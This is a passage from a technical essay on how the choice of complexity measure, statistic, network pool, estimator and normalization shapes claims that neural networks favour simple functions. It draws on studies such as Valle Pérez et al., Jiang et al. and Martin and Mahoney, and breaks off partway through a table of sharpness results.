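A constant scores 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, x scores 0.5 and x² scores 2/(1 + 2 + 2) × 2 = 0.8, and multiplying either function by ten leaves its score unchanged. But adding 100 to x² lowers its score to about 0.04, because M_0 measures the size of the output. The definition also fits real networks poorly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its derivatives beyond the first are zero wherever they exist, and its score stays below 1 however many pieces it has. Many smooth networks have non-zero derivatives of every order, which leaves d undefined.

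The paper uses the definition only as motivation and measures a different quantity. It splits each image into coarse structure, a middle band and fine detail, then blends one band at a time from one image into another and records how much the output changes. Its measure of simplicity bias is the change caused by coarse structure divided by the change caused by fine detail.

"Frequency" means different things in the two measures. In *Neural Redshift* it is how fast the output oscillates as the input changes, while in the ratio it is how fine the patterns in the image are. A linear function that responds only to fine texture is about as simple as possible by the Fourier measure, but its ratio would be close to zero, which would indicate the weakest possible simplicity bias.

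### How far the measures agree

Researchers usually defend their choice of measure by saying that it matters little because the measures agree. Mingard and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on Occam's razor, use Lempel-Ziv complexity throughout and justify it by noting that other measures give similar results. The main evidence is the correlation that Valle Pérez and colleagues found among their five measures, using 100 million random settings of the weights in their seven-input network. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared sensitivity, entropy, expression size and the critical sample ratio for 200,000 random Transformers and LSTMs, also on seven bits, and describe the correlation as significant. Neither Valle Pérez and colleagues nor Bhattamishra and colleagues give a coefficient in the text of their paper. Switching between measures gives a researcher much more room to get a favourable result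 if they correlate at 0.5 than if they correlate at 0.95.

Even measures that capture different things can be expected to correlate, because lopsided functions, which give the same output for almost every input, are simple on all of them. If a function outputs 1 for only t of the 2^n inputs, at most n × t single-bit flips can turn a 1 into a 0, and equally many turn a 0 into a 1, so a random flip changes the output with probability at most 2t/2^n. The function's smallest expression needs at most t terms, and when t is small its table has long runs of zeros, which compress well. The measures will therefore correlate across any sample in which lopsidedness varies widely.

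*Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about random perceptrons, which are networks with a single layer of weights. If a perceptron with n inputs has no threshold term, and its weights are as likely to be positive as negative, then the number of inputs for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1. The proof fixes the absolute sizes of the weights and shows that each of the 2^n ways of assigning signs gives a different number of ones. By contrast, a seven-input function chosen uniformly at random has between 47 and 81 ones more than 99% of the time.

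Mingard and colleagues tested whether a bias toward simple functions remains when the balance of ones and zeros is held fixed. They sampled 100 million random perceptrons with seven inputs and grouped the functions by their number of ones, so that entropy was constant within each group. In some groups, most clearly the balanced groups, functions with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity still tended to be more probable. The effect was weaker when they drew the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell-shaped one, although the distribution of entropy was the same in both cases.

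They could calculate the size of the effect for one function, in which a perceptron with five inputs copies its last bit. The last weight must be positive, the other four must be negative, and the last must be larger in magnitude than the other four combined. With uniformly distributed weights, the signs are right with probability 1/2^5 and the sizes with probability 1/5!, or 1/120. The perceptron can express 370 balanced functions, which together have probability 1/2^5, so copying is 370/120, or about 3.1, times as likely as the average balanced function. In their simulations with bell-shaped weight distributions, it was about ten times as likely.

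So the preference for compressible functions is more than a preference for unbalanced ones, at least in this small network. Valle Pérez and colleagues found something similar in training, where test error rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity and with Franco's measure even when every target function was balanced. But neither test compares the measures with each other at fixed entropy. The 2019 test also leaves out parity, the function on which compression and sensitivity differ most, because the perceptron cannot compute it.

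There is less evidence that the measures agree for larger networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled 250 random settings of a small convolutional network on 1,000 images and found that the probability of a labelling correlated well with its critical sample ratio. They used only that measure, which could not separate copying from parity above. Teney and colleagues report that their Fourier, polynomial and compression measures correlate closely, but on networks with two inputs. They also concede that none of the measures fully captures an architecture's biases. In their experiments with modular arithmetic, some types of network failed to generalize even after the researchers had adjusted the networks' preferred complexity to suit the task.

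Three versions of the same measure gave different results on text. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs to classify the sentiment of film reviews and measured sensitivity in three ways. They replaced words at random and counted changed labels, replaced words and measured the shift in the output probabilities, and added noise to the vectors that represent the words. The two versions that replace words correlated with the generalization gap, but the version that adds noise showed no notable correlation. Transformers also learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs on random Boolean data, but not on the reviews.

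*A Modern Look* compares the older path measure with its own frequency ratio on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The researchers made the activation functions of a 50-layer network progressively smoother, which should make the network's function simpler. The older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 at all five settings, while the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Depending on the measure, a researcher would conclude that smoothing has no effect on simplicity or a large one.

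### Choosing a measure because it predicts generalization

When complexity measures disagree, a researcher needs a reason to prefer one. If she chooses the measure that best predicts generalization, and calls it simplicity for that reason, then "simple functions generalize" is true by construction. She has shown only that at least one of the measures she considered tracks the generalization gap.

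Unlike the inflation by luck in the previous section, this problem can't be fixed by testing more networks. Even if the winning measure predicted the gap perfectly in every new experiment, the researcher would still have no reason to call what it measures simplicity.

Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiment on mixed parities shows how easily the effect of choosing a measure can go unnoticed. They trained networks on 30-bit strings, half labelled by the parity of the whole string and half by the parity of four particular bits, with the first bit showing which rule applied. On new strings, the LSTMs were almost perfect on full parity and at chance on four-bit parity, while the Transformers did the reverse. Four-bit parity has low sensitivity because flipping most bits doesn't change the label. Full parity has maximal sensitivity, but a very short program can compute it. A researcher who judged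 measures by how well they predicted generalization would choose program length after studying only LSTMs, and sensitivity after studying only Transformers. Both choices could lead to a published finding that simple functions generalize, with nearly opposite meanings of "simple".

Even careful studies sometimes choose or judge a complexity measure partly by how well it tracks generalization. Franco and a co-author designed their measure to capture how hard a Boolean function is to learn and generalize, and Franco then used it to show that simple functions generalize better. The formula was fixed, so the result could have come out otherwise, but the measure's design made it more likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that entropy is a poorer complexity measure than Lempel-Ziv because it predicts generalization less accurately. They also noticed that networks do well on some functions with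 the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity, and suggest that the bias must follow a stronger notion of complexity. That may be right, because Lempel-Ziv misses many regularities. But if good generalization on a complex-looking function is always taken to show that the function was simple, no result could count against the theory.

*Neural Redshift* claims that a network generalizes when the complexity it prefers matches that of the target, but its interpretation of one experiment is circular. Networks learned to estimate the value of a handwritten digit while a coloured band offered an easier cue. As the researchers raised the networks' preferred complexity, accuracy on the digit rose and then fell, and they interpret the peak as the point where the complexities match. The only evidence for a match at that point is the accuracy that the match is meant to explain. The modular arithmetic experiment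 avoids this problem because the researchers built three tasks whose frequencies they knew in advance. The peak moved towards higher preferred complexity as the task's frequency rose, as the claim predicts, and the accuracy results could have contradicted that prediction.

The newer measures for image models are also partly exposed to circularity. *A Modern Look* justifies its ratio by showing that it responds to smoother activation functions and to smaller scaling factors in the network's normalization layers, two changes that earlier work had linked to simplicity. The paper then uses the same altered models to relate simplicity to performance. The justification does not rely on generalization, which avoids the worst form of circularity, and the results do not uniformly favor simplicity. Models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on unfamiliar kinds of images but worse against attacks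 that use deliberately misleading images. But the argument assumes that the two changes make networks simpler. If they mainly do something else, such as making the models ignore fine texture, the ratio would respond in the same way and the performance results would be about texture.

The choice of measure is a bigger concern for Zhang and colleagues, because they chose the version of effective degree by its correlation with the generalization gap and then reported that correlation on the same networks. Penalizing effective degree improved accuracy, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that effective degree matters for generalization, but an accuracy gain cannot settle whether effective degree measures simplicity.

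### Whether every predictor favours simplicity

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2026 that every predictor is biased towards simplicity under some description length. If so, claiming that neural networks favour simple functions, without specifying a description length, does not distinguish them from other predictors.

A standard fact about codes shows why. Take any procedure that produces functions at random, and let P(f) be the probability that it produces f. Because the probabilities add up to one, there is a code that gives each function a description of

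$$L(f) = \lceil -\log_2 P(f) \rceil$$

bits, with no description being the beginning of another. A function with probability 1/8 gets three bits, and one with probability 1/1024 gets ten. The procedure now favours functions with short descriptions, because the code makes descriptions short exactly where the procedure puts its probability. This works even for a perverse network that mostly produces tables the Lempel-Ziv algorithm cannot compress. In its own code, those tables are the simple ones.

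Researchers have the same freedom with ordinary logical notation. Parity on three bits takes a longer formula than majority when both are written with AND, OR and NOT. If the notation also includes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, parity takes two connectives and majority takes four.

Someone who relies on Lempel-Ziv complexity can reply that nobody fitted it to neural networks. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published the algorithm in 1976. A claim of simplicity bias that uses it can also fail, so the claim is not true of every predictor by definition. It comes close to failing for some networks. Mingard and colleagues' 2023 networks with widely spread initial weights have a much weaker bias, and Teney and colleagues built an architecture out of sine waves whose random functions look like white noise. The same reply works for any measure that a researcher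 fixes before looking at the networks, including sensitivity.

There is a further reply for compression in particular. A code tailored to one predictor is only as short as it looks if one ignores the cost of describing the predictor. Kolmogorov complexity includes that cost:

$$K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f) + K(P) + c,$$

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. If the procedure itself is easy to describe, as "draw random weights and run this network" is, then the functions it produces often must have short programs in any general language. This is the reasoning behind the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues start from. It cannot show that a network has any strong preferences to begin with, a limit that Mingard and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper: it shows only that whatever the network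 strongly prefers is simple.

However, the inequality is stated for Kolmogorov complexity, and Lempel-Ziv complexity is a substitute that sometimes fails. The defence also covers only functions with a complete truth table, which an image classifier does not have.

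## Choosing the models and the correlation statistic

After settling on a measure, a researcher still has to choose which networks to test it on and which statistic to use. These choices can change a correlation's size and sign, and which of two measures looks better. Most of the evidence concerns measures computed from a network's weights, but the same problem applies to measures of function complexity, because a rank correlation depends only on the scores, regardless of how they were obtained.

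### A grid of 2,187 networks

Before 2019, most authors who proposed a complexity measure tested it on a few networks, often on toy problems. Jiang and colleagues set the pattern for later work by computing more than 40 measures on a grid of 2,187 networks, covering three values of each of seven settings. Batch size was 32, 64 or 128, and dropout was 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The networks had two, four or eight blocks of three layers, with 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer. The optimizer was SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp, each with its own three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. They trained all of these networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Including repeat runs and a sweep on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, they trained over 10,000 networks.

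Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy, the training loss, reached 0.01. This loss is low when a network gives high probability to the correct labels. Most people stop after a fixed number of passes through the data, but then networks that train faster fit the data more closely, and the training loss alone predicts the generalization gap well. Any measure that partly reflects the training loss would then score well too. They left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) for a similar reason. Networks trained with it generalize better and often can't reach a loss of 0.01, so a measure could score well just by picking them out. To save computation, they estimated the loss from 100 random batches, so the final losses still varied slightly around 0.01, and even this small variation had a tau of 0.15 with the generalization gap.

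The measures fall into five families:

- *Size* measures count the weights, or bound how many different labellings a network of that size could fit.
- *Norms* record how large the weights are, how far they moved from their initial values, or how much the layers can stretch an input.
- *Margins* and related measures record how confidently the network classifies its training images.
- *Sharpness* measures record how small a change to the weights is enough to push the training error to 10%.
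- *Optimization* measures record how many steps training took, or how much the gradient varies between batches.

Almost none of these measures capture function complexity. Margins depend only on the outputs, but they describe confidence on the training images. The closest is "input grad norm", in the appendix. Judging by its name, it measures how fast the output or the loss changes as the image changes, so it resembles sensitivity. Its tau averaged 0.38 over the five runs.

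### Kendall's tau and Psi

Tau over the whole pool compares every network with every other, about 2.4 million pairs, and most pairs differ in several settings at once. Jiang and colleagues also wanted a statistic that compares only networks that differ in one setting. To get the *granulated Kendall coefficient*, Psi, they take three networks that differ only in setting i, such as the learning rate, and compute tau for those three. They average this over all m = 729 combinations of the other six settings, and then average the results for the seven settings:

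$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{other settings}} \tau(\text{networks that differ only in } i), \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i.$$

Jiang and colleagues explain the point of Psi with a thought experiment about the depth-only measure. Two networks from the grid differ in depth two times in three, and when they do, the deeper one has the smaller gap about 77% of the time, which accounts for the measure's tau of 0.362. Its Psi is lower. When only depth varies, the measure has a correlation of 0.91 with the gap. When only one of the other six settings varies, the three networks being compared have the same depth, so the measure ranks them at random and its expected correlation is zero. Averaging over all seven settings gives a Psi of about 0.91/7, or 0.13. The paper reports 0.11 in its main text, and the average over its five runs is 0.13.

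The main results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Measure | Tau | Psi |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
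| The true gap plus random error of about 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound comes from a theorem that limits how large the gap can be. Its main term multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch an input. Theory suggests that a larger value should go with a larger gap, but in this pool it went with a smaller one for all seven settings. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a bound far above the actual gap can move in any direction, and Jiang and colleagues note that almost all such bounds are too loose to be informative about real networks. But a researcher who accepted either sign as support would have found one of the strongest relations in the study.

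The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit leaves it unchanged, which makes it a better candidate than most norms for claims about functions. Its correlation is positive for all seven settings in the main results, but an appendix table shows a negative correlation for dropout and a Psi of 0.280.

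The last row of the table is what Jiang and colleagues call an oracle, which ranks the networks by their true gap after adding random error. They describe the scaled sharpness measure as surpassing this oracle, but whether it does depends on the statistic. Sharpness scores higher on Psi, 0.516 to 0.487, but much lower on tau, 0.484 to 0.714. The likely reason is that two networks that differ in one setting tend to have similar gaps, so an error of 2 points often swaps their order, while gaps across the whole pool are further apart.

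### Six networks and a reversed sign

Suppose a researcher trains six networks at two depths and three learning rates.

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Complexity score | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | low | 1 | 4 points |
| B | 8 | medium | 2 | 3 points |
| C | 8 | high | 3 | 2 points |
| D | 2 | low | 4 | 9 points |
| E | 2 | medium | 5 | 8 points |
| F | 2 | high | 6 | 7 points |

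Among the three deep networks, and likewise among the three shallow ones, a higher score always goes with a smaller gap. Tau at fixed depth is therefore −1, and the simpler network in each of these six pairs generalizes worse. But every shallow network has both a higher score and a larger gap than every deep one, so score and gap agree in all nine pairs that mix depths. Tau over all six networks is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

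Pearson's correlation is 0.69, because the gaps differ much more between depths than within them. Psi is exactly 0, because it averages a correlation of 1 when only depth varies and −1 when only the learning rate varies. From the same six networks, a researcher could report that simplicity strongly predicts better generalization (0.69), is unrelated to it (0), or predicts worse generalization (−1).

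She can also change the result by changing the size of the grid. If she adds a third depth that continues the pattern, tau over the whole pool rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If she instead keeps two depths and tries six learning rates rather than three, it falls to 0.09. In both cases tau at fixed depth is still −1. Adding values to a setting adds pairs in which that setting differs, so how much each setting counts depends on the design of the sweep.

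This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds for a whole dataset disappears or reverses within its sub-groups. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, looked for it in about 150 networks released by the organizers of a contest on predicting generalization. The networks come in two sets, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN. Each set consists of sub-groups in which depth is fixed while settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay vary.

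Martin and Mahoney concentrated on two measures, both computed from the weights alone. The first, the average over layers of the log of the spectral norm (how much a layer can stretch an input), describes the *scale* of the weights. The second, Alpha, describes the *shape* of their distribution. To compute it, one fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues of each layer's weight matrix multiplied by its transpose, then averages the exponents over layers. A smaller Alpha means that more of the eigenvalues are very large. Learning theory suggests that a network with a smaller spectral norm should be better, and Martin and Mahoney's own theory predicts the same for a smaller Alpha.

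Their target was test accuracy, so a measure that works as its theory says should have a negative correlation. Tau for the SVHN set was:

| Sub-group | Spectral norm | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 10 layers | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 10 layers, a single batch size | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 |
| Average of the four | 0.36 | −0.63 |

Within sub-groups, Alpha behaved as its theory predicts and the spectral norm did not. When Martin and Mahoney plotted all the SVHN networks together, both trends reversed. The spectral norm fell as accuracy rose, in line with learning theory, and Alpha increased with accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 set, the pooled trends matched those within sub-groups.

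The reversal is weaker evidence than the numbers within sub-groups. Martin and Mahoney show it in plots and give no pooled coefficient. At 13 layers, the spectral norm has no trend to reverse. The SVHN set also has only three depths, so the pooled trend depends on how accuracy happened to differ among them. The warning still holds, because a researcher who had looked only at the pooled SVHN plot would have drawn the opposite conclusion about both measures.

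Martin and Mahoney say that often both conclusions are right, depending on the question. Differences between depths matter to someone choosing an architecture, while differences within a depth matter to someone tuning the training of a fixed one. They sensibly advise looking at each depth separately before pooling. But whether to split the data is also a researcher's choice, and on SVHN the split favours the measure from their own theory. They also mention several other measures that they tried and left out, some because they performed worse.

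### Rank correlation or linear fit

Martin and Mahoney report both tau and R² for each sub-group, where R² is the share of the variation in test accuracy that a straight line accounts for. Which measure looks better depends on the statistic. In the CIFAR-10 set, Alpha has the higher average R² (0.55 against 0.50), but the spectral norm's average tau is larger in absolute value (0.61 against 0.41). In one sub-group of five-layer networks, Alpha again has the higher R² (0.88 against 0.68) and the spectral norm the larger absolute tau (0.73 against 0.48).

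A measure can get a high R² by separating a few very good or very bad networks by the right distance, even if it ranks the rest poorly. Tau weights every pair equally, including pairs whose accuracies barely differ. Both statistics are reasonable, so a researcher who wants to support one of the two measures can justify using either.

R² also doesn't show the direction of a relation. In every CIFAR-10 sub-group, the relation for the spectral norm is the opposite of what learning theory predicts, yet its R² of 0.50 looks like moderate support for the theory.

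### What the averages in Psi can hide

Psi is an average of averages, so a middling value can come from very different patterns. In Jiang and colleagues' results, the Fisher-Rao norm, which weights a network's parameters by how much the loss depends on them, has a Psi of 0.154. But its correlation with the gap is 0.55 when weight decay varies and −0.55 when depth varies. The 0.154 alone makes it look like a weak measure, when it is fairly good for some changes and misleading for others.

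The average also depends on which settings go into it. Across all seven, the path norm scores 0.311 and the Fisher-Rao norm 0.154. Without depth, the Fisher-Rao norm scores higher, 0.27 to 0.21. A study that kept depth fixed, as many do to save computation, could therefore rank these two measures in the opposite order.

Each ψ is also an average, so different patterns can give the same value. With three networks and no ties, tau can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1. A ψ of 1/3 for the learning rate might mean that the measure orders two of the three pairs correctly at every depth, or that it orders every pair correctly at two of the three depths and backwards at the third. In the second case, someone who relied on the measure at the third depth would always pick the worse network, so it is worth looking at the worst setting as well as the average.

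Psi also excludes pairs of networks that differ in more than one setting, which make up over 99% of the pairs in the grid. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the Fisher-Rao norm may have a tau of only 0.078 because it captures the effects of single changes but not how they combine.

The most serious limitation of Psi is that it reduces confounding without removing it. When only dropout varies, dropout can still change both the measure and the gap, and Psi counts the resulting correlation in the measure's favor. Jiang and colleagues' baselines show how large this effect can be. When they ranked networks by each setting alone, the absolute correlations with the gap were 0.97 for dropout, 0.91 for depth, 0.74 for weight decay, 0.73 for the learning rate, 0.65 for batch size, 0.17 for width and 0.06 for the optimizer. If a score added up all seven settings, each counted in the direction that goes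 with a smaller gap, its Psi would be the average of these numbers, about 0.60. That is higher than the Psi of any measure they tested, even though the score uses no information about the trained network.

Psi is still an improvement on tau. On the house-number photographs, where depth matters more, the path norm's tau rose from 0.37 to 0.56 while its Psi barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.29. But Jiang and colleagues call Psi "only a *small step*" towards finding causes, so they added a conditional-independence test.

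### Which networks stay in the pool

A researcher has to decide at what loss a network counts as trained. When Jiang and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.01 to 0.1, the Psi of scaled sharpness fell from 0.516 to 0.256, while that of the path norm rose from 0.311 to 0.345, the highest of any measure at the new threshold. Both thresholds are defensible, but a different measure ranks highest at each.

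The researcher also has to decide what to do with networks that fail to train properly. Jiang and colleagues dropped the networks that did not reach the training threshold, less than 5% of the total. A rule like this, fixed in advance, is hard to fault, although it can bias the pool if the failed networks share a setting such as heavy dropout. Excluding networks after seeing the results is riskier. In Martin and Mahoney's SVHN set, Alpha does worst in the seven-layer sub-group, which they call very poorly trained when explaining why another of their measures fails there. They kept the sub-group, but dropping it would have moved Alpha's average tau from −0.63 to −0.76, and few readers would have objected.

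The effect of these exclusions depends on whether the target is test error or the gap between training and test error. Suppose one network makes no training errors and 12% test errors, and another makes 5% and 14%. The second has the smaller gap (9 points against 12), but the first is the better classifier. In Jiang and colleagues' pool the choice of target hardly matters, because nearly all the networks have less than 1% training error, so the gap and the test error are almost the same. It can matter a lot in a pool with badly fitted networks, where using the gap favours simplicity claims. A classifier that gives every image the same label is about as simple as a function can be and has a gap close to zero, yet it is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes. Adding more networks of that kind to a pool makes simplicity a better predictor of the gap and a worse predictor of test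 error.

### Keeping the data fixed

All 2,187 networks in the main sweep learned the same task from the same training images. The only other dataset formed a separate pool, so no comparison between networks tested whether a measure responds to harder data or to more data. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, argue that this leaves out an important test. They plot measures against the number of training examples and find that small changes in training, such as a different learning rate or SGD variant, can reverse the slope of the path norm's curve while barely affecting the network's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the path norm's steady positive correlations in the sweep, unless a measure can rank networks fairly well on a fixed dataset and still follow the wrong trend as the dataset grows.

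Their second example is a measure from the PAC-Bayes family, which bounds a network's error by comparing the trained weights with a distribution chosen before training. This measure uses the distance from zero weights. Zhang and Louis agree that it is among the most reliable measures and less sensitive to hyperparameter changes than many others, but it completely misses differences in how complex the data are. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the functions a network tends to express rather than on its final weights, does capture these differences. This bound is closer to what people mean by simplicity bias, but it doesn't assign a score to an individual trained network, so a sweep like Jiang and colleagues' could not have ranked the networks with it.

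## Choosing the estimator and the normalization

The name of a complexity measure leaves much of the calculation unspecified. Two researchers can apply the same measure, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity or sharpness, to the same networks and reach opposite conclusions because they used different settings (the estimator) or rescaled the result differently (the normalization). Papers often put these choices in an appendix, where few readers check whether another choice would have changed the result.

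### Settings of Lempel-Ziv complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues compute Lempel-Ziv complexity by multiplying a word count by log₂ L for a truth table of length L, except that a table of all zeros or all ones scores just log₂ L. For a constant function of seven bits, whose table has two words, the exception lowers the score from 14 to 7. Constant functions are the simplest either way, so the exception does not change a rank correlation. It does change a straight-line fit or an average, which matters because random networks often compute constant functions.

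The word count depends on which algorithm the researcher uses. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a variation of the one that Lempel and Ziv published in 1976, in which a new word can copy any earlier stretch of the table. In the better-known 1978 version, a new word has to be an earlier *word* plus one more symbol. For the functions of three bits compared earlier, the average number of words in the two directions is:

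| | AND | Copy | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 algorithm | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1978 algorithm | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 1978 algorithm can't distinguish copying a bit from parity on such short tables. With seven inputs it does somewhat better, but it still needs 22 words for the function that copies the first bit, when no table of that length can need more than 36. The 1976 algorithm needs 3 words for copying and a little over 20 for a random table. A researcher who used the 1978 version would find a much weaker relation between probability and complexity, and might attribute this to the network rather than the algorithm.

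The measured complexity also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. In numerical order, a function that copies the first of three bits has the table 00001111, and one that copies the last has 01010101. Both take three words under the 1976 algorithm, while copying the middle bit (00110011) takes four. These functions do the same thing to different bits, so the difference comes only from the listing. The difference here is small, and Valle Pérez and colleagues call the effect negligible for orderings that are themselves simple. But if a researcher lists the 128 inputs of a seven-bit function in random order, the table for copying a bit becomes a random arrangement of 64 zeros and 64 ones, which takes about as many words as a random function. Images have no numerical order, so a researcher compressing an image classifier's labels has to choose one.

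Valle Pérez and colleagues compare their scores with the bound P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b), whose constants a and b differ between complexity measures, partly because the measures have different scales. Entropy never exceeds 1, while Lempel-Ziv complexity can exceed 100 for seven inputs, so a has to be far larger for entropy. Any finite set of points lies below the bound if b is large enough, so "obeying the bound" means little if the researcher fitted b to the same data. The useful evidence is how steeply probability falls with complexity and how close the points come to a bound that the researcher fixed beforehand.

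The researcher must also decide what to do with rare functions. In a sample of 100 million random networks, a function that appears once gets an estimated probability of 10^−8, though its true probability may be far lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave such functions out of their plots, which is reasonable because the rare functions would form a flat line at the bottom that hides the downward trend. But leaving them out also makes the trend look cleaner, so a paper should report the exclusion.

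### Radius and sample in the critical sample ratio

The critical sample ratio is the fraction of sampled inputs that have another input within radius r with a different label. The researcher chooses both the sample and r. The Boolean version uses every input and a radius of one bit, which gives majority on three bits a ratio of 0.75. With a radius of two bits, the ratio for majority rises to 1, the same value as for copying and parity.

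The radius can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Network A changes its label only at ten evenly spaced points from 0.45 to 0.55. Network B changes its label only at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.01, inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Radius 0.1, inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Radius 0.01, inputs only from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |

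With the small radius, A is twice as complex as B. With the larger radius, A is half as complex as B, because A's ten changes are so close together that their neighbourhoods overlap. The sample matters as much as the radius, since A appears constant if all the sampled inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.3.

For their larger network, Valle Pérez and colleagues computed the ratio on photographs, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The result describes the function only in that part, which is probably the part that matters for generalization. A ratio computed on random noise would be a different quantity under the same name. With images, the researcher also can't check every nearby input, so she has to search for one that changes the label. A weak search misses some, which makes the network look simpler than it is.

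### The grid, the average and the SimBa score

The Fourier measure of Teney and colleagues depends on the spacing and width of the input grid. The spacing limits which frequencies the measure can detect. If a grid has eight evenly spaced points along a side, a cosine wave that completes seven cycles has the same values at those points as one that completes a single cycle. A wave that completes three cycles on one grid completes six on a grid twice as wide, so its score doubles if the researcher counts cycles per grid.

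Averaging the frequencies then reduces a whole spectrum to one number, so a single wave of frequency 5 gets the same score as an equal mixture of frequencies 1 and 9. The ranking can also depend on the weights. Suppose one function combines a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 with a wave of size 1 at frequency 9, and another is a single wave of frequency 2. Weighted by size, the mixture scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3, so it is more complex than the single wave, which scores 2. Weighted by squared size, it scores (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/10 = 1.8 and is simpler. A theoretical argument for squared weights is that they are the ones that link frequency to sensitivity in Boolean functions.

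Claims about an architecture require another average, over many networks with random weights. SimBa, a network design for reinforcement learning (training by reward) that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes with a simplicity score of this kind. The score is the average of one divided by complexity,

$$s = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{1}{C}\right),$$

where C is a Fourier-based complexity and the average runs over random weights. A higher score means a stronger simplicity bias.

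Simplicity can be scored by averaging the reciprocals of the networks' complexities or, just as reasonably, by taking the reciprocal of their average complexity, but the two methods can rank architectures differently. Suppose two random networks of architecture A have complexities 1 and 9, and two of architecture B both have complexity 3. B scores 1/3 under both methods, while A scores 5/9 under the first and 1/5 under the second, so the choice of method determines which architecture is rated simpler.

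| | A (1 and 9) | B (3 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1/complexity | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 1/average complexity | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A has a stronger simplicity bias than B by the SimBa score, which averages the reciprocals of the networks' complexities, but a weaker one by the alternative, which takes the reciprocal of their average complexity. The average of reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average, and the gap grows as complexity varies more from network to network. For the same average complexity, the SimBa score is therefore higher for architectures whose random networks vary more in complexity. It is also very sensitive to nearly constant functions. If 99 networks have a complexity of 3 and one has a complexity of 0.01, the score is 1.33, four times what it would be without that one network.

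Both averages are reasonable. An architecture gets a high SimBa score if it produces very simple functions at least some of the time, and a low average complexity if it rarely produces complex ones. Using the median removes the need to choose between them, because with an odd number of networks the median of the reciprocals is the reciprocal of the median.

Any average over random networks also depends on the distribution from which the researcher draws the weights. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' small Boolean network, different distributions barely changed how probability was spread over functions. The choice mattered more when they used random networks to bound the test error of trained ones. Their bound is low if random networks often label all the training images correctly. They estimate how often this happens with a statistical model that very wide networks approach, and the model requires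 a value for the variance of the weights. With a variance of 1, the bound for fully connected networks was higher for MNIST (handwritten digits) than for Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), although Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify. With the values they chose for their main results, the bound was higher for Fashion-MNIST.

Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the best variance would be the one that most closely matches the behaviour of SGD. The variance they measured in trained weights was ten times smaller than the values they had used, and using it pushed the bound above 50%, which is useless for a task with two classes. They argue that the measured variance may not be the right one because it also depends on the shape of the region of weights that fit the data. That may be true, but when theory recommends a setting that nobody can measure directly, researchers end up choosing it by its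 results.

### One sharpness measure, many versions

Weight-based measures have more settings, and Jiang and colleagues ran enough variants to show how much each one matters. The simplest setting is the reference point. The distance measure, which sums the squared differences between a network's final and initial weights, had a Psi of −0.341. Replacing the initial weights with zero turns the measure into the squared norm of the weights and raises Psi to 0.052. It also changes the correlations for batch size, learning rate, optimizer and weight decay from negative to positive.

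The sharpness measures have three settings that vary separately. Their starting point is a bound on test error:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert w - w^0 \rVert^2 \log(2\omega)}{4\alpha^2} + \text{a term that is the same for every network in the sweep}.$$

Here w is the trained weights, w⁰ is the reference point, and ω is the number of weights. The perturbation size α is the largest amount by which every weight can shift in the worst direction while training error stays at or below 10%. A sharp network has a small α and so a high score. The PAC-Bayes versions replace the worst direction with random noise of size σ.

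A researcher can take the initial weights or zero as the reference point, or drop the distance altogether and use only 1/α². She can also apply the same limit to every weight or scale the limit to each weight's size, which Jiang and colleagues call "magnitude-aware". The values of Psi on CIFAR-10 are:

| | Full bound, distance from initial weights | Full bound, distance from zero | Perturbation size only |
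|---|---|---|---|
| Worst direction, same limit for all weights | 0.248 | 0.398 | 0.406 |
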